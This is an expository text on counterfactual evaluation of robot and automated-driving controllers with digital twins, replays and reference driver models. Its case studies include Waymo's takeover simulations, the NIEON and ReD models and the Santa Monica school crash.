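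A simulator can rerun a scene exactly. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) gets its correct answers by replaying a scene in the driving simulator CARLA with only the car's action changed. But those answers are correct only for CARLA's world, and a twin's rerun likewise shows what would have happened in reality only as accurately as the twin matches it.

### Two models with the same crash rates

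Suppose A crashes in 10% of situations and B in 6%, and engineers know both rates exactly. The table shows two models of what would happen in 100 equally likely situations.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both controllers would crash | 6 | 0 |
| Only A would crash | 4 | 10 |
| Only B would crash | 0 | 6 |
| Neither would crash | 90 | 84 |
| Share of A's crashes that B would have avoided | 40% | 100% |

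In Model 1, all the crashes might happen on slippery roads, where B brakes a little sooner and avoids the four mildest. In Model 2, A might brake too gently for pedestrians, while B always stops for them but sometimes brakes so hard that the car behind runs into it. Trials cannot distinguish the models, because each trial runs only one controller and both models predict the same two rates.

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the crash rates, and let $q$ be the share of situations in which both controllers would crash. The share of A's crashes that B would have avoided is then

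$$\text{PN} = \frac{p_A - q}{p_A}.$$

The overlap $q$ cannot be less than zero or more than the smaller crash rate, 6%. With $q = 0.06$ the share is 40%, and with $q = 0$ it is 100%. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this share the probability of necessity and give its general bounds:

$$\frac{\max(0,\;p_A-p_B)}{p_A} \;\le\; \text{PN} \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_A,\;1-p_B)}{p_A}.$$

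They prove that the bounds are sharp, so no cleverer analysis of the same two rates can narrow them.

Courts have often used a rule based on the lower bound, assigning responsibility only if the relative risk, $p_A/p_B$, exceeds 2. Above that ratio, the lower bound exceeds one half, so it is "more probable than not" that the cause was necessary for the harm. Here the ratio is 1.67, so a claim against A's maker would fail the test even though B might have avoided every one of A's crashes.

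Narrowing the range takes further assumptions or data. One common assumption is monotonicity, which here means that B never crashes where A would have been safe. This rules out Model 2 and fixes the share at 40%.

Engineers can also learn more by combining field records with randomised trials than from either alone. Suppose trials give crash rates of 10% for controller A and 6% for controller B, but in ordinary service, where each runs on half the trips, both have a crash rate of 10%. B must have run on trips that were unusually hard for it. Since its average over all trips is 6%, it would have crashed on only 2% of the trips A made. B would therefore have avoided at least 80% of A's crashes in service.

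Recording more about each situation sometimes narrows the range. If A crashes only on wet roads and B only on dry ones, B would have avoided all of A's crashes. If both crash only on wet roads, the range may stay at 40% to 100%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds using whatever researchers know about the causal structure, even if they cannot draw the full diagram.

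### Choosing a controller and explaining a crash

A manufacturer choosing between A and B needs only a twin with the right crash rates, because both models predict four fewer crashes per 100 situations with B. A twin can also be trained specifically to compare policies. *DT²* first estimates from recorded data how well each candidate policy would do, then trains the twin to rank the policies in the same order. This led to better policy choices than conventional training.

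An investigator of a single crash needs to know whether B would have avoided it, which depends on the hidden mechanism that produced the crash. The mechanism also matters to the people at risk. Switching from A to B harms nobody in Model 1, but in Model 2 it saves ten people and injures six others who would have been safe with A.

### Marginal, joint and structural fidelity

*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (Laudy, 2026) sorts causal claims by what a twin must get right to support them. The paper is about people who do or don't receive a treatment, but the argument also applies to comparing two robot controllers.

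| Fidelity | What the twin must get right | What it supports | What can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | The outcomes under A and under B, taken separately, in each kind of situation | Which controller is safer, and by how much | Real runs of each controller, ideally assigned at random |
| Joint | Also how the two outcomes go together in the same situation | The share of A's crashes that B would have avoided | Nothing directly; the separate outcomes only set bounds |
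| Structural | Each link in the chain from controller to harm | How much of a fall in injuries is due to lower impact speed | Tests of each link, but not of how the links combine across two controllers |

To check structural fidelity, engineers might use a test track to measure how a controller affects impact speed, and a crash dummy to measure how impact speed affects injury.

The framework has five levels of validation, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 compares the overall spread of simulated and real outcomes under each controller. Level 1 repeats the comparison within groups, such as wet roads at night, so that errors in different groups cannot cancel out. Level 2 checks predictions of individual runs, and Level 3 compares the simulated difference between the controllers with the difference measured in a randomised trial. Levels 0 to 3 all concern marginal fidelity. Level 4 consists of stress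 tests, which show how far an answer depends on assumptions about the joint outcomes but cannot confirm those assumptions.

If engineers have real runs only of A, they have to assume that the twin is about as accurate for B. Laudy adds an error term for this assumption and expects it to be small when the two options are similar and work through the same mechanism. The error can be large when B puts the robot in conditions that A did not. For example, the model of the quadruped ANYmal matched gentle leg movements but lacked the battery limit that constrained the real robot at high speed.

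Laudy gives an example of two simulators that agree on everything observable. In both, people score 6 on average with a treatment and 5 without it, with a variance of 4 for each score. The simulators differ in the correlation between a person's two scores. If it is 0.9, 87% of people benefit from the treatment, and if it is −0.5, 61% do. Laudy puts the lowest possible share at 60%, but that holds only if the two scores jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution. Otherwise the share could be as low as about 20%, with most people losing a little and a few gaining a lot.

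Every robot twin contains an assumption of this kind, often by accident. If an engineer reruns a scene with the same random seed, both controllers face the same simulated gusts and sensor noise, whereas a new seed changes them. If every crash were purely a matter of such chance, new seeds would make the outcomes independent, and B would avoid 94% of A's crashes in the simulation. Laudy recommends computing the answer both ways to see how much it changes. Even with the same seed, the two runs may differ in more than the controller. When B brakes earlier, the program may draw its random numbers in a different order, and a simulated pedestrian who stepped out in the first run may stay on the kerb in the second.

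### Showing a twin wrong without certifying it right

Laudy's first three levels compare the twin with recorded runs, and these comparisons can mislead unless the choice of action was random or depended only on recorded facts. Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, illustrate the problem with a fleet of cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends one with old pads into a skid. The data do not include pad age, but the drivers know it, and those with old pads avoid braking hard.

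Suppose half the cars have old brake pads. Every recorded hard stop succeeds, although hard braking across the fleet would succeed only half the time. A twin that models only new pads matches the data perfectly, while a correct twin appears wrong. Pad age is an unmeasured confounder, meaning it influenced both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data.

Cornish and colleagues call a twin "interventionally correct" if its outputs have the same distribution as the real outcomes would have for every starting state and sequence of actions. They show that no amount of data from past operation can establish this without further assumptions. Sometimes the driver did something other than the action in question, so the outcome of that action is missing. The missing outcomes could take different values without changing the records, so the same records are consistent with different distributions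 of real outcomes.

Confounding is easier to rule out for robots than for human drivers. A robot's policy chooses actions from its sensor readings, so if the log keeps all of the policy's inputs, nothing unrecorded influenced the choice. Confounding returns when a remote operator takes over, when staff send newer robots to harder sites, or when the log leaves out some inputs. Also, if a policy always takes the same action in a given situation, the log has no record of the alternatives in that situation.

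Records can still prove a twin wrong. Suppose drivers braked hard in a share $p$ of emergencies, with an average outcome of $m$, and that every outcome lies between $y_{\text{lo}}$ and $y_{\text{up}}$. If all of them had braked hard, the average $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ would satisfy

$$p\,m + (1-p)\,y_{\text{lo}} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[Y] \;\le\; p\,m + (1-p)\,y_{\text{up}}.$$

The economist Charles Manski published these bounds in 1990. He filled in the missing outcomes first with the worst possible value and then with the best. If 80% of drivers braked hard and 95% of those stopped in time, then between 76% and 96% of all drivers would have stopped in time had everyone braked hard. A twin that predicts 99% is wrong, whatever the confounders, but the bounds can't rule out a twin that predicts 85% or 77%. In the brake-pad fleet the bounds are 50% and 100%, so they can't rule out either the correct twin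 or the faulty one.

The bounds become very wide for long sequences of actions, because few records follow any particular sequence to the end. Cornish and colleagues tighten them by selecting the records whose intermediate outcomes stayed within chosen ranges for as long as the records followed the sequence. These records are often much more likely to follow the rest of the sequence.

For their case study, they compared Pulse, an open-source simulator of the human body, with hospital records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The actions were hourly doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, over the first four hours of care. Doctors choose these doses partly from what they see at the bedside, so confounding is likely. The team used 583 patients to decide what to test and the rest to run the tests.

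Of 1,442 hypotheses that would hold if Pulse were correct, 85 were rejected after a correction for the number of tests. The rejections covered nine quantities. Pulse gave values that were too low for blood chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. Manski's original bounds yielded 22 rejections from 690 hypotheses. None of the 162 hypotheses about heart rate was rejected, but this does not show that Pulse's heart rates are correct, since the bounds may have been too wide to detect an error.

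Directly comparing simulated and recorded averages would have misled the team. In one pair of examples for blood bicarbonate, the test rejected only the simulation that looked closer to the records.

The method needs no access to the twin's internal workings, so engineers could apply it to robot logs. But it assumes that conditions stay the same after the test. A twin that passed a test against last year's warehouse records may be wrong about a new warehouse.

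### Causal graphs for choosing tests

Engineers can choose among the many possible tests of a twin by using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each arrow implies a test, since changing the first variable should change the second. The graph also shows which common causes to adjust for, so engineers can often use existing runs instead of making new ones.

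Somers, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Counterparts*, tried this on a twin of the UR10, an industrial arm with six joints. They drew a graph for two neighbouring joints and ran the twin 105 times from random positions to random targets. They estimated how each joint's angle halfway through a movement depended on other angles. As expected, a joint's halfway angle depended on its own final angle. Changing the final angle by 2.8 radians shifted the halfway angle by 1.45 radians (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.92).

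The graph also had an arrow from the first joint's starting angle to the second joint's halfway angle, because the team believed that a safe path must take every joint into account. The estimated shift was only 0.14 radians, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.62. The team concluded that the twin planned the second joint's path without regard to the first, and so might approve movements that would be dangerous on a real arm.

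That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The interval includes zero but extends to 0.62 radians, or 36 degrees, so it does not rule out an effect. The paper reports estimates for 14 changes of angle, but the estimated effects are proportional to the changes, so they amount to one fitted slope. The twin was also not connected to a physical arm, and the real UR10 might plan its paths in the same way. The graph did provide a specific relationship to check on the hardware.

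Somers and colleagues drew their graph by hand, but *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) derives a graph from the data of each driving scenario and checks 200 of these graphs against the data. Other work starts from a failure and looks for the smallest change that would have prevented it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses a third of its simulation runs to find which conditions were necessary for the failure, then searches for changes to them. With a budget of 400 runs, it found smaller changes than a rival method and random search did in almost every setting. According to the review *Applications of Causality in Software Testing* (2026), researchers mostly use causal methods for debugging and interpreting results, and less often for designing tests.

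### Does known physics solve the problem?

Engineers may object that these difficulties belong to medicine, because the equations of motion for a braking car are well known, but nobody has equations for how a patient will respond to a drug. Cornish and colleagues partly agree. They prove that the data cannot be confounded if each new state follows exactly from the recorded states and actions, and they consider this condition reasonable in some low-level physics and engineering settings.

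The braking example from the start of this reference is such a case. A vehicle that travels at speed $v$, starts braking after a delay $t$ and slows at a rate $a$ reaches a pedestrian at distance $d$ with an impact speed given by

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v^2 - 2a\,(d - vt),$$

or stops in time if the right-hand side is zero or less. At 10 metres per second and 12 metres, the controller with a delay of 0.5 seconds hits the pedestrian whenever $a$ is below about 7.1 metres per second squared. The controller with a delay of 0.2 seconds hits her only when $a$ is below 5. The faster controller would therefore have avoided exactly those crashes in which the road allowed a deceleration of 5 or more.

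The hidden mechanism here is a single number. An investigator can work it out from the log, which is the first of Pearl's three steps. The equation also justifies monotonicity, because a shorter delay never raises the impact speed. If A and B differed only in this delay, crash rates of 10% and 6% would mean B avoids exactly 40% of A's crashes. The same reasoning works for an arm moving through free space if its twin has the right parameters. As the sliding block showed, a good fit to one recording doesn't guarantee that the parameters are right.

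The equation treats the pedestrian as a fixed obstacle, but real people react. If the car brakes 0.3 seconds earlier, she may hear it and jump back, or freeze in its path. The driver behind may fail to stop. Earlier braking can then cause a crash that later braking would have avoided, so monotonicity no longer holds. Equations of motion don't predict her reaction, and the log contains only what she did when the car braked late. The CARLA benchmark avoids this problem by having the other road users follow fixed scripts whatever the car does.

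Physical contact makes it hard to know what would have happened, even when no people are nearby. *Repetition as Reinforcement* (2026) notes that sensor noise, uneven friction and contact, and motor delays make a real robot's movements vary even when it receives identical commands. Even if the twin's contact equations are accurate, a grasp can succeed or fail because of a difference in position too small for the log to record. If a robot drops a glass, a twin can therefore estimate the probability that another controller would have held on, but cannot determine for certain whether it would have.

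An investigator can still learn from rerunning the event many times, using every road friction, contact position and human reaction that fits the log. If B avoids the harm in all the reruns, the conclusion does not depend on which of them is right. If B avoids it in only some, the share of reruns in which it does depends on how likely she considers each reaction, which she cannot learn from the log of one crash.

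## Replays of recorded drives and reconstructed crashes

Most of the evidence from replays concerns cars. Investigators need a detailed record to rerun an event, and for road vehicles they often have one. Automated cars log their sensor readings and commands throughout each trip. Police forces and national agencies keep archives of crashes between human drivers, some detailed enough for engineers to reconstruct the last few seconds. Millions of people also drive the same streets, so engineers can ask how a person would have responded in the car's place. Warehouse robots keep logs too, but there is no comparable archive of their accidents, and often no person does the same job in the same way.

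A replay has six steps.

1. Reconstruct the event. Engineers recover the position and speed of each road user at each moment, along with the road layout and anything that blocked a driver's view.
2. Choose the moment of change. Up to this point, the simulation follows the record exactly.
3. Put a different driver in one of the vehicles. This can be another version of the software or a model of a human.
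4. Keep everything else as recorded, unless another road user would have noticed the difference and reacted.
5. Run the simulation forward until the vehicles collide or the danger passes.
6. Convert any impact into a probability of injury, using its speed, its angle and what the vehicle hit.

The second step involves a trade-off. If engineers switch to the new driver one second before impact, nearly all of the replay comes from the record, but the new driver starts with a speed and position that another driver chose. If they switch a minute earlier, the new driver can choose its own speed and lane. But the other cars may then no longer be where the record puts them, and a pedestrian may no longer step out at the same moment.

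### Waymo's takeover simulations

When Waymo tests its cars on public roads, a trained safety driver often sits behind the wheel and takes over if something looks dangerous. Takeovers prevent crashes but hide what the software would have done. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used replays to find that out. The paper covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, with safety drivers in 2019, and another 65,000 miles without them up to September 2020.

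For each takeover, they gave the driving software the car's position, velocity and acceleration just before the safety driver intervened, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulated the next few seconds. They used the software version running at the time, because later versions had benefited from the lessons of these same events and would have done misleadingly well. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped at any moment with the recorded position of another road user.

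An overlap in the replay does not prove that there would have been a collision, because the other road user's recorded motion cannot respond to the simulated Waymo. Suppose a Waymo starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crossing. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian is not going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. In the replay, the safety driver does not take over and the Waymo keeps slowing, so the recorded car behind drives through it. A real driver would probably have braked. Where paths overlapped, Schwall and colleagues therefore replaced the other road user's recorded motion with a model of human collision avoidance, which brakes or swerves after a realistic delay.

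More than 99.9% of the takeovers ended without contact in the replay. The team first counted 20 real contacts and 27 simulated ones. Two of the real contacts had happened after a takeover and would have been somewhat worse without it, so the team counted them as simulated instead, giving 18 real contacts and 29 simulated ones.

| Expected severity | Real contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
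| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10% chance of a minor injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
| The same, with an airbag deployed in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or critical injury | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 17 contacts that might have injured someone happened only in simulation. So did 14 of the 15 angled collisions, which typically happen at junctions. Most of the rear-end contacts (14 of 16) really happened, presumably because a safety driver can do little about a car approaching from behind. Anyone counting only the real contacts would have concluded that other drivers mostly ran into the back of Waymo's cars, and would have missed the risk of collisions at junctions.

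Schwall and colleagues stress that the replays predict possible outcomes and cannot establish what would have happened. In one replay, a car drove towards the Waymo on the wrong side of the road at night. The Waymo braked to a halt, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The team had assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If they had assumed an alert driver, the replay might have ended without a crash.

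The human model also produces only one response to each situation, so every replay counts as either a contact or no contact. Real drivers respond differently from one another, and some are distracted by their phones. The published percentages imply at least 29,000 takeovers. If one in 1,000 of those that ended safely in simulation would have ended in contact in reality, the number of simulated contacts would double. The true share may be much smaller, since few takeovers involve safety, but the model in effect sets it to zero. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning each replay a probability of contact instead.

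The replays also stop at the first impact, so they miss any second collision that is worse than the first. In police records for comparable roads, about 1% of crashes between vehicles and 5% of the fatal ones had such a second collision.

The mileage is also too small to support strong conclusions about severe injuries. With none in 6.1 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of about one per 2 million miles, and even that limit depends on counting simulated outcomes as observations.

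The takeovers don't show how well an ordinary driver would have done, either. Waymo picks its safety drivers for their good records, trains them in defensive driving and watches them for signs of drowsiness. They don't have to steer or navigate, so they can give their full attention to possible danger. A comparison with ordinary human driving needs a different kind of driver in the replay.

### NIEON and the collision avoidance tests

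A reference driver model simulates an attentive human driver. Engineers compare how the model and an automated vehicle respond to the same conflict. Waymo's best-known model is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", which represents a driver who is never drunk or drowsy and never looks away. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point out in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no such driver exists, because everyone sometimes glances at the controls or reaches for something.

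The first part of NIEON determines when the modeled driver responds. It starts timing when events first depart from what a driver would expect, for example when a car that should be stopping at a junction does not slow down. The faster the conflict develops, the sooner the modeled driver responds. The second part determines what the driver does. It simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever has the best outcome. This makes NIEON a demanding standard, since a real driver has to choose before knowing the result.

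Waymo uses the model in its collision avoidance tests, which new software must go through before it drives without anyone behind the wheel. The tests cover conflicts in which another road user does something surprising and the Waymo vehicle has to react urgently. Engineers take the scenarios from human crashes and near misses, from Waymo's own test drives and from experts' knowledge of the vehicle and its operational design domain. They stage many of the scenarios on a closed track, record the sensor data and replay it with each new version of the software. Real recordings preserve sensor noise, which can affect the timing of an emergency stop. For scenarios that are hard to stage, engineers increasingly generate the sensor data by computer. They also run some scenarios with a real car on the track to check the simulated results.

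Kusano and colleagues group the scenarios by type of conflict and type of road user, and the software has to do at least as well as NIEON in each group. A good result with cars therefore cannot make up for a poor one with cyclists. Within a group, the software can still do worse than an attentive human in some scenarios.

Passing the tests does not establish a crash rate, because the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur. In the risk formula from the first section, the tests provide evidence about $P(h \mid x, \pi)$, the chance of harm in a given situation, but not about $P(x)$, the frequency of that situation. They also leave out sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately, and conflicts that the Waymo vehicle starts.

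### Sixteen conflicts from fatal crashes in Chandler

The most direct published comparison between Waymo's software and NIEON uses real fatal crashes. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) reconstructed ten years of fatal crashes between human drivers in the part of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. In 16 simulated conflicts, they put the software, and then NIEON, in the place of the road user who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move.

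| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 of 16 (75%) | 10 of 16 (62.5%) |
| Collisions not prevented | 4 | 6 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Sixteen cases are too few for a precise estimate. If they are a random sample of such conflicts, the exact 95% confidence interval is 48% to 93% for the share that the software prevents and 35% to 85% for the share that NIEON prevents.

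These intervals overlap heavily, but they don't account for both drivers facing the same conflicts. A better comparison uses only the conflicts in which one driver prevented the collision and the other did not. Scanlon and colleagues report that the software left a lower serious-injury risk than NIEON in every simulated event, which presumably means every event in which any risk remained. If so, the software prevented all ten collisions that NIEON prevented, and two more. If the two drivers were equally good, both of these differences would favour the software by chance one time in four. The count of prevented collisions is therefore weak evidence that the software is better.

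The severity of the collisions is stronger evidence. NIEON collided in six conflicts, and the software did better in all six, avoiding two of the collisions and reducing injury risk more than NIEON did in the other four. If each were equally likely to do better in any conflict, the software would do better in all six only one time in 64. NIEON did not do better in any of the 16 cases, but by the exact version of the rule of three, conflicts in which it would do better could still make up as much as 17% of the total.

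The 93% figure is also sensitive to single cases. If all the original crashes carried the same risk, each would account for about 6 percentage points. One more collision as severe as the original would lower the software's result to about 87%, close to NIEON's 84%.

None of these margins accounts for errors in the simulation, which could affect all 16 cases in the same direction. Kusano and two co-authors, Johan Engström and Trent Victor, work for Waymo, which developed both the software and NIEON. An outside team could test the result by rebuilding the same crashes with its own model of an attentive driver. The 84% figure for NIEON is not new support, since Kusano and colleagues cited the same number in 2022 from an earlier study of reconstructed fatal crashes, probably many of the same ones.

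The choice of crashes also limits the study. An archive of human crashes contains only situations that a human failed to handle. Replaying them can show which of those crashes the software would have avoided, but not the crashes that only the software would have had. In the second model in the theory section, controller B avoided all of A's crashes but caused six new ones.

The takeover simulations include some possible examples. In four of them, a driver tried to pass the Waymo on the right as it slowed for a right turn with its indicator on, and the Waymo turned into that driver's path. In three other events, one real and two simulated, a pedestrian or cyclist ran into the side of a Waymo that had just stopped. Schwall and colleagues note that the Waymo may have slowed and stopped in a way the person did not expect.

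Scanlon and colleagues also distinguish between avoiding a conflict and avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun, and they measured only the second. In each replay, the software and NIEON entered a conflict that had already arisen, so the study doesn't measure how well either one avoids getting into conflicts.

### The Santa Monica crash

This distinction became important after a crash in Santa Monica, California. At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. The facts come mainly from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had dropped off a passenger at the school, turned left from a stop sign and driven north at 17 mph. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth,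 went round its front and ran across the road behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Five days later, Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car had detected her as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

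These three speeds are enough for a rough check. The calculation is the author's own, not Waymo's or the investigators', and uses a contact speed of 6 mph. Braking at a constant rate $a$ over a distance $s$ lowers the square of a car's speed by $2as$ (the braking equation from the theory section).

For the Waymo, $2as = 17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, in miles per hour squared. It would have stopped before reaching the girl from any speed up to $\sqrt{253} \approx 15.9$ mph, so approaching just over 1 mph slower would have avoided the collision. For the modelled human, $2as = 17^2 - 14^2 = 93$, so the highest speed that would have allowed a stop in time is $\sqrt{93} \approx 9.6$ mph.

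The second figure is too strict because it assumes the driver starts braking at the same point on the road at any speed. A slower car covers less ground while its driver reacts, which leaves more room for braking. The last column of the table allows for this by assuming a response time of 0.8 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared. With those values, the human could have stopped in time from about 13.5 mph.

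| Approach speed | Waymo | Modelled human, braking from the same point | Modelled human, braking after 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits at 6 mph | hits at 14 mph | hits at 14 mph |
| 16 mph | hits at 1.7 mph | hits at 12.8 mph | hits at 11.7 mph |
| 15 mph | stops | hits at 11.5 mph | hits at 9 mph |
| 13 mph | stops | hits at 8.7 mph | stops |
| 10 mph | stops | hits at 2.6 mph | stops |

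In every row, the car is assumed to be the same distance away when the girl runs out. If the car had driven more slowly all the way from the corner, it would have been further back when she ran out and had even more room.

The difference between impact speeds of 14 mph and 6 mph corresponds to only about 0.3 seconds of response time. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the Waymo braked over 3.6 metres and the modelled human over 1.3, and a car at 17 mph covers the 2.3 metres between them in 0.3 seconds. A person who responded that much sooner than the model would have matched the Waymo, while one who responded 0.2 seconds later than the model would have hit the girl at the full 17 mph. People's response times vary by more than this, so the single figure of 14 mph is falsely precise. It is still plausible that the software reacted faster than most people would have.

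### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, thinks Waymo made the wrong comparison. Waymo had not named its model, but Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* likens the claim to those based on NIEON. Such a model covers how a driver responds once the child is visible, but not how much caution the driver should have shown before that. Koopman argues that a child appearing between stopped cars near a school at drop-off time is predictable, and that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that such a driver might also have taken a different route. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

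The calculation supports his point about the physics. With the same reactions, the Waymo would have avoided the crash if it had approached just over 1 mph slower. A driver with the modelled human's slower reactions would probably also have stopped in time if they had chosen to pass the queue at 13 mph. Waymo's replay excluded this possibility by starting the human at 17 mph.

It is harder to say what a careful driver would have done on that street. Koopman contrasts such a driver with a robot that "obliviously drives at the posted speed limit", but the Waymo was well below the 25 mph limit. It may have been driving cautiously or still speeding up after the turn. But the crash happened only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone, and at 15 mph the Waymo would have stopped in time. Measurements of how fast people drive past the school at drop-off time would give a better starting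 speed for the simulated human than the robot's own speed.

The official accounts also differ about the scene. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, wrote in the document opening its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, with other double-parked vehicles, children and a crossing guard nearby. The NTSB, drawing on video from the school and the car, describes a queue of cars at a stop sign. These details affect how much of the road a driver could see and how much caution the scene called for.

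NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school, the same question Koopman raised. The agency asked Waymo for the video of the 30 seconds before contact and for every simulation related to the crash. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the answers are blank, so outsiders cannot check what response time or braking the 14 mph figure is based on. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, has called on Waymo to release the video to the public. As of September 2026, the NTSB's account was still preliminary and gave no probable cause.

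### ReD, a reference driver that can plan ahead

In June 2026, Waymo introduced a reference model called ReD, short for Reference Driver. The company says the model can represent "proactive avoidance", in which a competent driver anticipates a risk and never enters the conflict. Koopman had found anticipation missing from the earlier model, but Waymo did not present ReD as a reply to him.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind ReD, a joint project of Waymo and Delft University of Technology. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that living things act to avoid surprising observations. For a driver, staying in lane at a steady speed is expected, and a collision would be very surprising. The model repeats five steps many times a second.

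First, it estimates where the other vehicle is and how fast it is moving. Like a person, it cannot read distances and speeds directly, and has to infer them from the size of the vehicle's image and how fast the image grows. A vehicle of width $W$ at distance $D$, approaching at relative speed $v$, fills an angle $\varphi$ that grows at a rate $\dot\varphi$, where

$$\varphi \approx \frac{W}{D}, \qquad \dot\varphi \approx \frac{Wv}{D^2}.$$

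Halving the distance makes the image grow four times as fast. The model cannot detect growth below a certain rate, so it is slow to detect braking by a distant car.

Second, it predicts what the other vehicle might do by simulating many possible paths. It gives more weight to paths that follow the rules of the road, such as staying in lane or giving way. Without this weighting, it would brake or swerve for every oncoming car that could cross the centre line. Once another driver breaks a rule, it gives more weight to paths with further violations.

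Third, the model measures how badly its current plan is likely to turn out and adds this "surprise" to a running total. It makes a completely new plan only when the total reaches a threshold. If the surprise per second is constant, doubling it halves the wait, so the model reacts faster in more urgent situations.

Fourth, the model generates a limited number of alternative plans for braking, steering or both, to reflect how little a person can think through in a second. It also includes a 0.2-second delay for moving a foot between the pedals.

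Fifth, it chooses the plan $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy,

$$\text{EFE}(\pi) = -\,(\text{pragmatic value}) - (\text{epistemic value}).$$

Pragmatic value is high when the driver maintains the desired speed and lane, avoids harsh braking and steering, keeps a safe distance, and does not crash, or at least crashes less severely. Epistemic value is high when the plan will reveal something useful, such as what is behind a parked van.

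In one simulated run, the simulated driver is following another car at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind, when the car in front brakes hard. The driver takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise for a new plan, and 0.2 to move a foot, so the driver's car begins to slow 1.4 seconds after the braking began.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three kinds of conflict between two vehicles. They adjusted its parameters by hand to fit the first two and kept them unchanged for the third.

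In the first scenario, the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. The model took longer to respond when the gap between the vehicles was larger, much as people did. In the second scenario, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane at one of three angles. Most people in a driving simulator avoided a crash when the angle was steep or shallow, but most crashed at the medium angle, where they could not tell which way the car would go. The model showed a similar pattern and crashed in 82% of its runs at the medium angle. This fell to 52% when the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans.

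The third conflict is the strongest test, because the model had not been fitted to it. A car turns right at a red light into the path of a driver who has right of way. In one version the turning car first waits at the line, and in the other it does not stop. Schumann and colleagues ran each version 96 times and compared the results with the first responses of 26 people. Like the people, the model mostly avoided a crash in the first version and often crashed in the second, and its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of theirs.

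ReD therefore reproduces human weaknesses as well as strengths. When the researchers removed either the accumulation of surprise or the uncertainty about the other car's path, the model, unlike the people, avoided every crash with the car that did not stop. This realism helps predict what an attentive person would do, but it does not establish what a careful driver should do. Waymo calls ReD a benchmark of a "careful, competent" driver, but the second and third tests compare it with ordinary participants in driving simulators.

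The published tests also provide little evidence about anticipation. All three begin with a vehicle in view that then does something unexpected. Removing the epistemic value, the part that rewards finding out what is hidden, made no significant difference except to response times behind a braking car. The support for anticipation comes mainly from other simulations. For example, *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström and Wei, 2023) applied an earlier version of the model to driving past an object that blocks the view, and human-like caution emerged without a specific rule to slow down.

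Two of the limitations that Schumann and colleagues list apply directly to Santa Monica. The model estimates motion from how fast an image grows, which works for a vehicle straight ahead but not for a pedestrian stepping into the road from the side. It also cannot yet account for several hidden road users, such as children behind a line of cars.

With those additions, engineers could run the replay needed to address Koopman's objection. They would have to start it before the girl came into view, perhaps as the car left the stop sign, and let the reference driver choose its own speed past the queue. Waymo has released research code for the model under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers could attempt this too. They would first need to check the model's chosen speeds against those of real drivers passing a school at drop-off time.

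## Generated scenarios: searching a simulator for rare failures

Replays test a controller only in recorded situations. To find other failures, engineers generate new situations in the simulator. They specify how likely each speed, gap or sensor error is, draw a combination at random, run the controller and record the outcome. These likelihoods define the base model, $p_0(x)$, for a scenario $x$. Good controllers seldom fail, so engineers use rare-event simulation to find unlikely failures, then reweight them to estimate their probability under $p_0$.

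### Why plain sampling takes too long

Plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling, draws $N$ scenarios from the base model and counts the failures. If the true failure probability is $p$, the estimate has a relative error $\varepsilon$ of about

$$\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \approx \frac{1}{p\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a one-in-a-million failure and a relative error of 10%, $N$ is 100 million runs. About 100 of them would fail, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%.

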